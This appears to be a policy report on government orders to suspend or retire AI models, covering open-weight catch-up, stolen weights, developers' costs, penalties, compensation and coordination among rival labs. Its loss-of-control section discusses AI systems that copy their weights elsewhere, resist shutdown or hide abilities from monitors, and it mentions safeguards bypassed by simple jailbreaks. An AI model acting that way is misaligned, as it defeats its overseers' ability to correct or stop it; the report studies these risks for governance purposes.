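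All of these measures work best on people who obey the law. Getting hospitals to stop using an unreliable model that gives bad advice removes most of the harm. But a ban on commercial use does almost nothing to stop a skilled criminal group, which needs only one copy of a model and some rented or stolen computing power. Lawful users bear the burden in both cases. Harry Godfrey, who runs a trade association for start-ups, said a ban on open models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He was talking about a general ban. An order against one model would hurt far fewer companies, especially if they could switch to another.

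### How long a retirement keeps a capability scarce

Even when an authority retires a hosted model completely, open-weight developers will probably match it before long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index that combines many tests. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, came out on November 4, it matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and by December 3 it was 93 days. Epoch AI's own index gave an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.

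The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that estimate for Epoch AI in October. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Suppose an open model takes time G to match a closed one, and the authority retires the closed model after it has been on sale for time A. The retirement then keeps the capability out of open models for about G − A, or not at all if A is larger than G.

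| Estimate of the gap (G) | Retired at launch | Retired after 2 months | Retired after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, overall: 3 months | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| Epoch AI, overall: 4 months | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| AISI, cyber: 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 2–5 months | 0–3 months |
| Barry, cyber: 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 4–5 months | 2–3 months |

Fable 5 came out on June 9, and by Raschka's figures the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it by November 4, 148 days later. If Commerce had permanently retired Fable 5 on June 12, open-weight models would have caught up with it within about 145 days, assuming that other developers had kept to the same schedule.

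That assumption may be wrong. Some developers rely on distillation, so shutting down the strongest model could slow them down. They might also decide not to publish their models' weights. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time, and a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

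The estimates also assume that test scores track the dangerous ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the truth. Companies may also have unreleased models that reached the same level earlier. But rivals may already be selling an equally capable closed model, in which case the retirement only keeps the ability away from people who want to use it without a company monitoring their account.

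A few months' head start on open-weight models can be very valuable to defenders who use it, though Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open-weight progress had made restrictions on Mythos pointless. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities and weak safeguards, arrived about five months later. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its limited release worked, but such a head start is clearly useful.

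Finding a security flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet shipped. An authority that gains five months by retiring a model should therefore use them to get software companies to fix their products and customers to install the fixes.

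The authority should also review the retirement when an open model catches up with the retired one. At that point, rivals would cause nearly all of the harm anyway, and keeping the closed model off mainly hurts its customers. This doesn't apply if the authority retired the model for a loss-of-control fault, because a rival with the same test scores may not have that fault.

### Stolen and leaked weights

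Models have already leaked through people who had permission to hold them. In February 2023, Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the models on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access, and the company left the file up.

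Once a leak is public, the authority has the same options as for any open-weight model, with the advantage that nobody has a licence to use it. But a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would probably run it on its own chips and tell no one, so the authority would have no website to contact or customers to warn.

Retiring the original could make matters worse, because the thief would keep the model while defenders lost it. A short suspension makes sense if the thief may still be inside the developer's network. After that, the better response to a stolen cyber model may be to give more defenders supervised access to the original so they can look for the flaws the thief will be looking for.

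They can do this only if somebody tells them about the theft. None of the four kinds of incident in the AI Kill Switch Act clearly covers stolen weights, so the bill might not require a developer to report a theft. Developers also have a reason to keep quiet, since the news would alarm customers and investors. A shutdown law should require developers to tell the authority within hours, even if the public learns later.

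### A system running outside its owner's control

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was a mild version of this problem because, as far as is publicly known, the model still ran on computers OpenAI could turn off. If the model had copied its weights to other people's machines, shutting it down at OpenAI would not have removed those copies.

Governments would have trouble deciding when such an emergency had begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and regular exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed graded warning levels. Level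 3 means repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across different products, and level 5 means that control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. Few government orders would still be effective at level 5, so emergency powers should be available by level 3 or 4.

The next difficulty is working out who is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far. They asked for faster technical analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

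*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) outlines such a plan. It separates accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers at individual facilities and at national level, like the ones that halt stock markets. Operators could install many of these now with little political difficulty. A system that resists calls for measures that officials can escalate step by step, under authority agreed in advance. In either case, the government contains the system, then removes it before lifting the restrictions, because a surviving copy could otherwise start again.

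Shutting down these copies requires power over more than the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act targets companies that build AI systems, so it would be of limited use against a system running in somebody else's data centre. The shutdown clause that the UK government opposes would at least reach data centres. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants emergency powers to get information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. Those powers would help in the first hours, when the developer knows more about the system than anyone else. China has also started planning, and a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

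*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines drastic last-resort measures on the scale of a global internet shutdown. A shutdown would cut off hospitals, payments and food distribution along with the AI system, and no head of government would order one on a doubtful report. Gruetzemacher therefore argues for preparing essential services to survive a shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to authorise containment if they know the damage will be manageable.

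### Deciding before release

Since nobody can recall published weights, an authority that wants any say over an open-weight model has to use it before they come out.

The risk assessment has to cover a longer period as well. Suppose a model carries a 0.5% chance each month of enabling a major attack. If it is hosted and the authority can stop it within a month of finding the problem, the chance of an attack in that month is 0.5%. If the weights are public and defences take two years to catch up, the chance is

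1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁴ ≈ 11%.

Testers should also assume that users will remove the safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Testers can learn little about what a model could do for someone who has retrained it by measuring how the original model refuses requests.

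Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed models, and says Anthropic has never supported a ban on open weights. Anthropic would gain from rules that slowed open competitors, but that doesn't affect the merits of his argument. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute has called for a regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

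A waiting period before the release of weights would be a useful condition. The developer would first offer a model above some capability threshold as a hosted service, then publish the weights six months later if no serious fault had appeared. During that time, the developer could still fix faults that emerged. The condition would bind only developers within the regulator's reach, and the strongest open-weight models currently come from China.

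The waiting period would delay benefits that open release provides and a hosted service can't. Independent researchers can examine the weights and repeat an experiment years later without asking the developer for access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal, and a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code. Mozilla also found that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price, which puts pressure on the companies that sell closed models.

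Most of these benefits don't need the most capable model, so a rule with a high threshold would leave the cassava model alone. The rule would do more harm to competition at the frontier and to protection against a foreign government shutting off access. That protection is probably the best argument for open weights after June 2026. The order against Anthropic had no effect on anyone running an open model on their own computers. A hospital in Kenya has good reason to want that security, and it wouldn't lose much by using a model six months older to get it.

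## What retirement costs the owner, and how penalties and compensation change its choices

A developer that has to retire a model loses the profit on future sales, some of its customers, part of its investors' confidence and the chance to earn back what it spent on training. The larger this loss, the more the developer gains by hiding a fault, disputing the evidence or secretly keeping the model running. Penalties make those choices more expensive. Compensation reduces the loss from complying, but it also reduces the financial risk of building a dangerous model in the first place.

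### What the June suspension cost Anthropic

The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence so far of what a shutdown costs a frontier developer. Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The report gives no figure for lost sales.

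Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, or $129 million to $178 million a day. Ramp, a business payments company, found that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of its customers' spending on Anthropic's models in the month after the relaunch. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) warns that this sample leans towards technology firms. If Fable 5 would have sold equally well in June, its 18 days offline cost Anthropic roughly $265 million to $365 million in sales. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers could use Anthropic's other models, which stayed on sale.

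Lost profit was smaller still, because a model that is off uses no chips. Anthropic doesn't publish margins for individual models, but Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, puts its third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, which leaves a margin of 42%. The margin on a finished model is probably higher, because the $9.9 billion includes other computing, such as training. Fable 5 brought in 11.4% of third-quarter revenue, so at a 42% margin it earned about $8.9 million a day, or about $800 million over three months.

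Few customers seem to have left. In June, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share barely moved, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). This measure would not reflect a customer that stayed but halved its spending. In the card data from Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), an index of all AI spending fell from 782 in May to 474 in June, then rose to 990 in July. Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 48% in June to 68% in July. A few large bills can swing Slash's numbers, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they fit Hammond's account of a temporary loss.

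A longer suspension of an older product could hurt the owner much more. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had built a business on it. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, and one that spent months rewriting its software for a rival's model might never come back. The risk of suspension may also deter some foreign buyers from signing up at all. At the G7 summit, President Macron suggested that Europeans wouldn't buy American models if they feared Washington might "flip the switch", according to the law firm Cravath (2026).

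The terms of a model's return can also reduce its owner's sales. Ramp's economist told Hammond that the administration's data-retention rules had hampered Fable 5's adoption, though less than its high price had.

Anthropic was privately owned in June, so it had no daily share price from which to measure investors' reaction. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the effect instead. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), it lowered the bottom of its range for Anthropic's value after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once the controls ended. Its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These estimates come from one forecaster's model, but the listing wasn't delayed. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected during the suspension.

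The money spent on training is gone whether the model runs or not, so it shouldn't affect the owner's decision to obey a retirement order, but future bills should. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion comes to about $190 million a day, slightly more than the company's daily revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic could use the chips for its other models if it had to retire one, but it would still owe the money if it had to retire them all.

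### How the fear of an order changes behaviour

A developer that expects to lose a faulty model has less reason to look for faults. Suppose its staff suspect a fault that they couldn't fix. If they run the test and confirm it, the company loses the $800 million it would have earned. If they don't, there is a 10% chance that the fault causes an incident, after which the company loses the model anyway and pays damages of D. Testing is in the company's financial interest only if

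$800 million < 0.1 × ($800 million + D),

which means that D has to be more than $7.2 billion. Most faults are easier to fix than this one, and a developer that can fix a fault has every reason to find it early. An authority can strengthen that reason by promising that a fault the developer finds, reports and repairs will lead to a short suspension at most.

Late reporting is an old problem in other industries. Some General Motors employees knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could turn off a car's engine and disable its airbags, but the company didn't recall the cars until 2014. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Carmakers had five working days to report a safety defect, but the most the regulator could fine GM for the delay was $35 million, about two hours of the company's revenue. GM paid another $900 million to settle a criminal case more than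 a year after the recall.

A developer can also gain from contesting the evidence if the model stays on during the dispute, because each day is worth $8.9 million and even a very expensive legal team costs less. This is a good reason to keep an order in force during an appeal, as the House bill does. A developer who objects may still be acting in good faith. Dario Amodei may simply have thought the evidence against Fable 5 was weak, and the upcoming share sale gave Anthropic a reason to end its dispute with the government (Fortune, 2026).

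A developer can also protect a model by making customers depend on it. A developer that expected a shutdown order could offer hospitals and power companies large discounts, knowing that an authority would hesitate to cut them off. Stan reported that security leaders protested against the June order, but they had their own reasons, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had set out to make them depend on Fable 5. A developer could also be slow to remove abusive customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

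The last distortion is that developers may sell less and keep more in-house. Fortune (2026) suggested after the order that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. That would be good if it led to more testing, but a developer could instead delay the release and use the model internally, which the House bill doesn't cover. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. A model can therefore be worth a great deal to its owner even if it earns nothing from customers.

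### Setting a daily penalty

The House bill's maximum penalty for defying an order, $20 million a day, is easy to compare with the wrong number. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter was about $185 million a day, so the penalty is 11% of revenue, which sounds mild. The company's adjusted operating margin was 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so the same penalty is 72% of its adjusted operating profit, which sounds severe. Neither percentage shows whether disobedience pays. Most of the company's revenue arrives whether it obeys or not, so the penalty has to exceed what the company earns from the one model it is supposed to turn off:

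daily gain = R × s × m × (1 − k)

where R is the company's daily revenue, s is the model's share of it, m is the margin after running costs, and k is the share of customers' spending that would move to the company's other models.

If the authority catches the company, it can charge the penalty for every day of the violation. The company's gain also grows with each day, so the length of the violation doesn't affect whether the penalty deters. The penalty deters when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the $20 million daily penalty, is greater than the daily gain. The table uses R = $185 million and m = 42%.

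| Model's share of revenue | Spending that would move to the owner's other models | Daily gain from disobeying | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% (Fable 5 in July) | Half | $4.4 million | 22% |
| 11.4% | None | $8.9 million | 44% |
| 50% | Half | $19 million | 97% |
| 50% | None | $39 million | None is high enough |

The bill's penalty would probably have been enough to enforce an order against Fable 5, because nobody can sell a model to the public in secret. But if a product brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, the company could openly defy the order, pay the maximum fine every day and still earn more than it would by complying. The $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover the fines for 20 years.

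Secret internal use is harder to deter. In the earlier inspection example, inspectors had only a 3% chance of finding a model that ran on a single server. At those odds, a $20 million penalty has an expected cost of $600,000 a day, and a few researchers working with a frontier model might produce that much value.

The bill's lower maximum penalty, $2 million a day for late incident reports, is too small to deter delay. If a prompt report would take a model like Fable 5 offline, each day of delay earns the developer between $4.4 million and $8.9 million. Reporting late would be profitable even if the authority caught every late report.

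Any fixed sum also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $15 million a day, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A $20 million penalty would have exceeded the company's daily revenue then, but a year later it was only 11% of that revenue. Congress could avoid this by setting the maximum at twice the model's own daily revenue. With a margin of 42%, this would deter violations whenever the chance of getting caught exceeded 21%, however large the company became. A model without sales would still need a fixed minimum.

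### The EU's 3% fine

The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in "the preceding financial year". In EU competition cases, similar wording normally means the year before the Commission's decision. If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the cap would therefore be based on the company's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion. The maximum fine would be $138 million, or about 18 hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

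If the decision came a month later, in January, the maximum fine would be based on 2026 revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year, so if the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for the year would be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion, 11 times the maximum for a December decision.

If a quarter of Fable 5's sales were in the EU (an assumption, since Anthropic's sales there may be quite different), defying a withdrawal would bring the company about $2.2 million a day. A fine of $138 million would equal 62 days of that income, and a fine of $1.5 billion nearly two years. For a model that brought in half of the company's revenue, the same fines would equal two weeks and five months of EU income. The 3% is a cap on a fine, not a daily rate, so a company willing to pay it could keep selling the model until the Commission reached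 another decision.

### Court orders and personal liability

A court can keep raising a fine until the company complies. In 1988, a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation plan it had agreed to. The fine started at $100 and doubled each day, up to a cap of $1 million a day set by an appeals court. The city council gave in as the fine approached the cap. A fine on an AI developer that started at $1 million and doubled daily would reach $64 million on the seventh day, more than any daily gain in the table.

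Under the House bill, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to stop a violation that was about to occur. A federal injunction binds people who know about it and help the company break it, which could include a cloud provider. A court can jail executives for contempt if they refuse to obey.

Personal liability matters because shareholders pay a company's fines, while the executive who decided to keep the model running may hold stock that gains from the decision. The judge in Yonkers also fined individual council members $500 a day, but the Supreme Court overturned those fines in 1990 because he should have tried fining the city alone first. A statute can impose personal liability directly. Since 2002, the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and a wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. A shutdown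 law could similarly require a named executive to certify that every known copy had stopped. The law should punish only lying, because executives who could go to prison for an honest mistake about a forgotten server would have a reason to avoid looking for other copies.

### Whether the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts have rarely applied this requirement to dangerous property. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedar trees that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards, and the Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to pay for the trees' value. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court refused compensation for oil depots in Manila that the US Army had blown up to keep them from the Japanese.

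A more recent case is closer to a shutdown order. In 2018, a federal rule required owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire much faster, to destroy them or hand them in. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government owed the owners no compensation, because federal law already banned machine guns when they bought the devices. (The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 for a different reason, that a bump stock doesn't turn a rifle into a machine gun.) By the same logic, the government would be less likely to owe developers compensation if Congress passed a shutdown law before they trained the models it might be used against.

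The government is very unlikely to have to compensate an owner for a suspension. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The outcome is less certain for permanent retirement, because judges would weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the nature of the government's action. The owner would have the strongest claim if officials took the weights and used them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court made the government pay for raisins it had demanded from growers to support prices. An authority that holds a sealed copy as evidence should therefore avoid running it for its own purposes.

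Germany compensated the owners of its nuclear plants even though the law required little compensation. In late 2010, the government extended the plants' permitted lives, but it reversed the decision a few months later, after the Fukushima disaster. The Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in 2016. But it found that companies were owed some compensation for investments they had made relying on the extension, and that two of them were owed some for electricity allowances they could no longer use. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, and they dropped their lawsuits.

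Germany agreed to pay the owners of lignite coal plants €4.35 billion to close them. For hard coal plants, it held auctions in which owners bid the payment they would accept to close. The maximum bid fell over time, and owners who waited too long would have to close without payment. In the first auction, in 2020, the average payment was about €66,000 per megawatt, far below the maximum of €165,000. Critics of the lignite deal argued that part of the money was wasted because rising carbon prices would have closed some of the plants anyway.

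AI models become obsolete much faster than power plants, so a government would run a greater risk of paying for a closure that would have happened anyway. Fable 5's successor, for example, came out within about three months. The nuclear case is a more useful guide to reliance. An owner that relied on an authority's clearance to release a model has a fair claim to compensation if the authority then retires it without new evidence, but a much weaker claim if testers find a previously unknown fault.

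### Paying for cooperation without rewarding danger

The argument for compensation is that it gives owners less reason to hide faults or fight retirement. If retirement costs $800 million and the government pays half, the owner saves only $400 million by concealing the fault. But compensation also gives the owner less reason to prevent the fault. Suppose a $20 million testing programme would cut the chance of a forced retirement from 10% to 5%. Without compensation, the programme saves the owner an expected $40 million, so it is worth running. If the government covers 75% of the loss, the expected saving falls to $10 million, and the owner is better off skipping the programme.

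Britain's rules on bird flu partly avoid this problem. The government pays farmers for healthy birds that it culls to contain an outbreak, but not for birds that are already sick. A farmer who reports quickly has more healthy birds left, so gets more money.

An AI law could copy the idea by paying owners more the earlier they report a fault, and nothing if they hide it. Even then, the payment should probably cover only the direct costs of cooperating, such as moving customers to another model and storing the weights. Paying for lost profits would give the most money to developers whose dangerous models sold best. An owner should recover its full losses only if a court finds that the authority had no reasonable basis for the order. The prospect of such a ruling would also make officials think harder before issuing an order.

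### Bonds, insurance, liability and licences

Other tools work before an order exists, when the owner still has choices about testing and design.

| Tool | What it changes for the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bond posted before release | The authority already holds money that the owner forfeits by disobeying | Hard for small developers to afford |
| Insurance | A riskier model costs more to cover | Insurers may lack the data and the money |
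| Liability that grows after a warning | Each ignored warning raises the damages | The owner can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Time-limited licence | The model comes off sale unless the owner makes the case for renewal | Overworked regulators may renew by default |

A bond has to be large. The authority would need to hold $1.6 billion to deter a concealed violation that is worth $800 million to the owner and has a 50% chance of being discovered. If tying up that money costs 5% a year, the owner pays $80 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford and a start-up couldn't. Scaling the bond to the model's sales would help smaller companies. The authority should also hold actual money rather than a promise to pay. American coal companies have to guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine, but some states accepted the companies' own promises, and several of the largest companies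 then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

Insurance could put someone with money at stake in charge of checking a developer's safety work. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power. Under a law from 1957, each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law also caps the operators' liability, so the public bears the risk of any larger loss. An insurance policy for AI should exclude fines and losses from shutdown orders, because covering them would weaken the developer's reason to avoid them.

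Increasing a developer's liability works well in the period between a warning about a system and an order to shut it down. A developer might owe ordinary damages for a fault nobody had noticed, and three times as much if it had ignored a credible warning. The higher rate should apply whether the warning came from outside testers or the developer's own. If only internal findings counted, the developer could keep its damages down by not looking for faults.

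Under a time-limited licence, an owner who stalls over test results loses sales instead of gaining them, because permission to sell the model lapses after, say, 12 months. The licence would also weaken a claim for compensation, because the owner never had a right to sell the model for longer. The EU approves the active chemicals in pesticides this way, usually for ten years at first, but regulators have repeatedly extended approvals because reviews ran late. An AI regulator with too few testers would probably extend licences too. A licence to sell wouldn't restrict the owner's internal use of the model unless the law also required a licence for that.

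### Incident reports and whistleblowers

All of these tools depend on someone finding out about a problem. The House bill allows 15 days to report an incident. The voluntary code of practice for the EU AI Act is faster, asking for a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights or a model copying itself to an outside system.

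If a company decides to say nothing despite a deadline, the authority needs an employee to speak up. The House bill doesn't protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. That covers the safety team, but perhaps not the engineer who set up a secret server.

Rewards might do even more than protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties are above $1 million. On the same terms, someone who exposed a 30-day violation of a shutdown order could receive between $60 million and $180 million if the company paid the maximum. Suppose 20 people have to know about a secret deployment, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

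1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%.

That makes the expected penalty under the bill's $20 million fine about $12.8 million a day, enough to deter a violation that earned as much as Fable 5 did. A project that only three people know about has a 14% chance of being exposed this way, so the authority would still need inspectors.

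## Getting competing developers to accept the same rule

A developer can remove some dangers by retiring its own model, whatever other companies do. If a mistake in training has taught one model to hide its abilities from monitors, turning that model off ends the problem. But if three companies sell models that are equally good at breaking into computers and one of them retires its model, its customers, including any attackers, will move to the other two. This puts r close to 1 in the decision rule p × H × (1 − r) > C. The developer loses its market and prevents very little harm, so it has good reason to resist an order that applies only to itself.

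### A two-company example

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, each sell a model with the same dangerous ability, and each can keep its model running or retire it. The numbers below are invented and represent each company's profit minus its share of the damage if something goes wrong.

| | Beta retires | Beta keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha retires | 5 each | Alpha −4, Beta 8 |
| Alpha keeps running | Alpha 8, Beta −4 | 2 each |

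Both companies do better if both retire than if both keep running. But if Beta retires, Alpha gets 8 by running and only 5 by retiring. If Beta keeps running, Alpha gets 2 by running and −4 by retiring. Running is therefore Alpha's better choice whatever Beta does. The same is true for Beta, so both keep running and get 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made the same comparison about the real companies last summer.

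Now suppose the law requires both companies to retire their systems. A company that keeps its system running is caught with probability q and then pays a penalty F, so it pays qF on average.

- If Beta retires, Alpha does better by retiring when 5 > 8 − qF, which means qF > 3.
- If Beta keeps running, Alpha does better by retiring when −4 > 2 − qF, which means qF > 6.

Joint retirement holds once the expected penalty, qF, exceeds 3, because neither company gains by breaking it. Once qF exceeds 6, each company does best by retiring, whatever its rival does. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty F would have to exceed 6 for the first result and 12 for the second.

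When qF is between 3 and 6, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If qF is 4, Alpha should retire its system only if it thinks Beta is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If qF is 5, that threshold falls to one-third. Inspectors can therefore help even when they find no violations, because confirming that Beta has retired its system gives Alpha a reason to retire its own.

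The model leaves out a lot, including the fact that real companies deal with each other repeatedly. The threat of retaliation can then hold an agreement together without any fine. If one act of cheating would end cooperation for good, Alpha would be choosing between 5 in every period and 8 once followed by 2 in every later period. Cooperation pays if Alpha values the next period's payoff at least half as much as this one's. But this assumes Beta can catch up after Alpha cheats, and in AI a few months of secret progress might put a company ahead for good.

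Full compliance is also less likely with more than two developers. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five do is only about 59%. The companies' incentives also differ. One whose model sells badly may be quite willing to retire it if the market leader has to retire its model too.

The table's largest omission is the public. It doesn't show why the companies get 5 each when both retire. They might gain because the world is safer, or because they have stopped competing and can charge more for their other products. The payoffs for a price-fixing cartel would look much the same, which is why antitrust law makes private agreements of this kind so difficult.

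### What the companies said

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 closely followed the logic of the example. The company had introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy had included a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

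Anthropic (2026) had other reasons for the change besides competition. In a post explaining the new version, it admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. The company also thought that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one developer to build alone.

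Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions, delaying until it can. Neither commitment covers the case where one competitor is careful and another isn't, so a single reckless company releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Understandably, Anthropic has in effect declined to accept the −4 in the table.

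Anthropic went further on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. It wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is close to a conditional commitment, though "expect" is weaker than "promise". Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause would need a trigger, a condition for lifting it, and someone to judge both, but it didn't propose any of the three.

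On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed among themselves. The statement commits nobody to anything, and people who disagree can sign such a statement more easily.

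On September 12, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a series of possible international agreements that Amodei set out in order of difficulty. The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, followed by testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a full pause.

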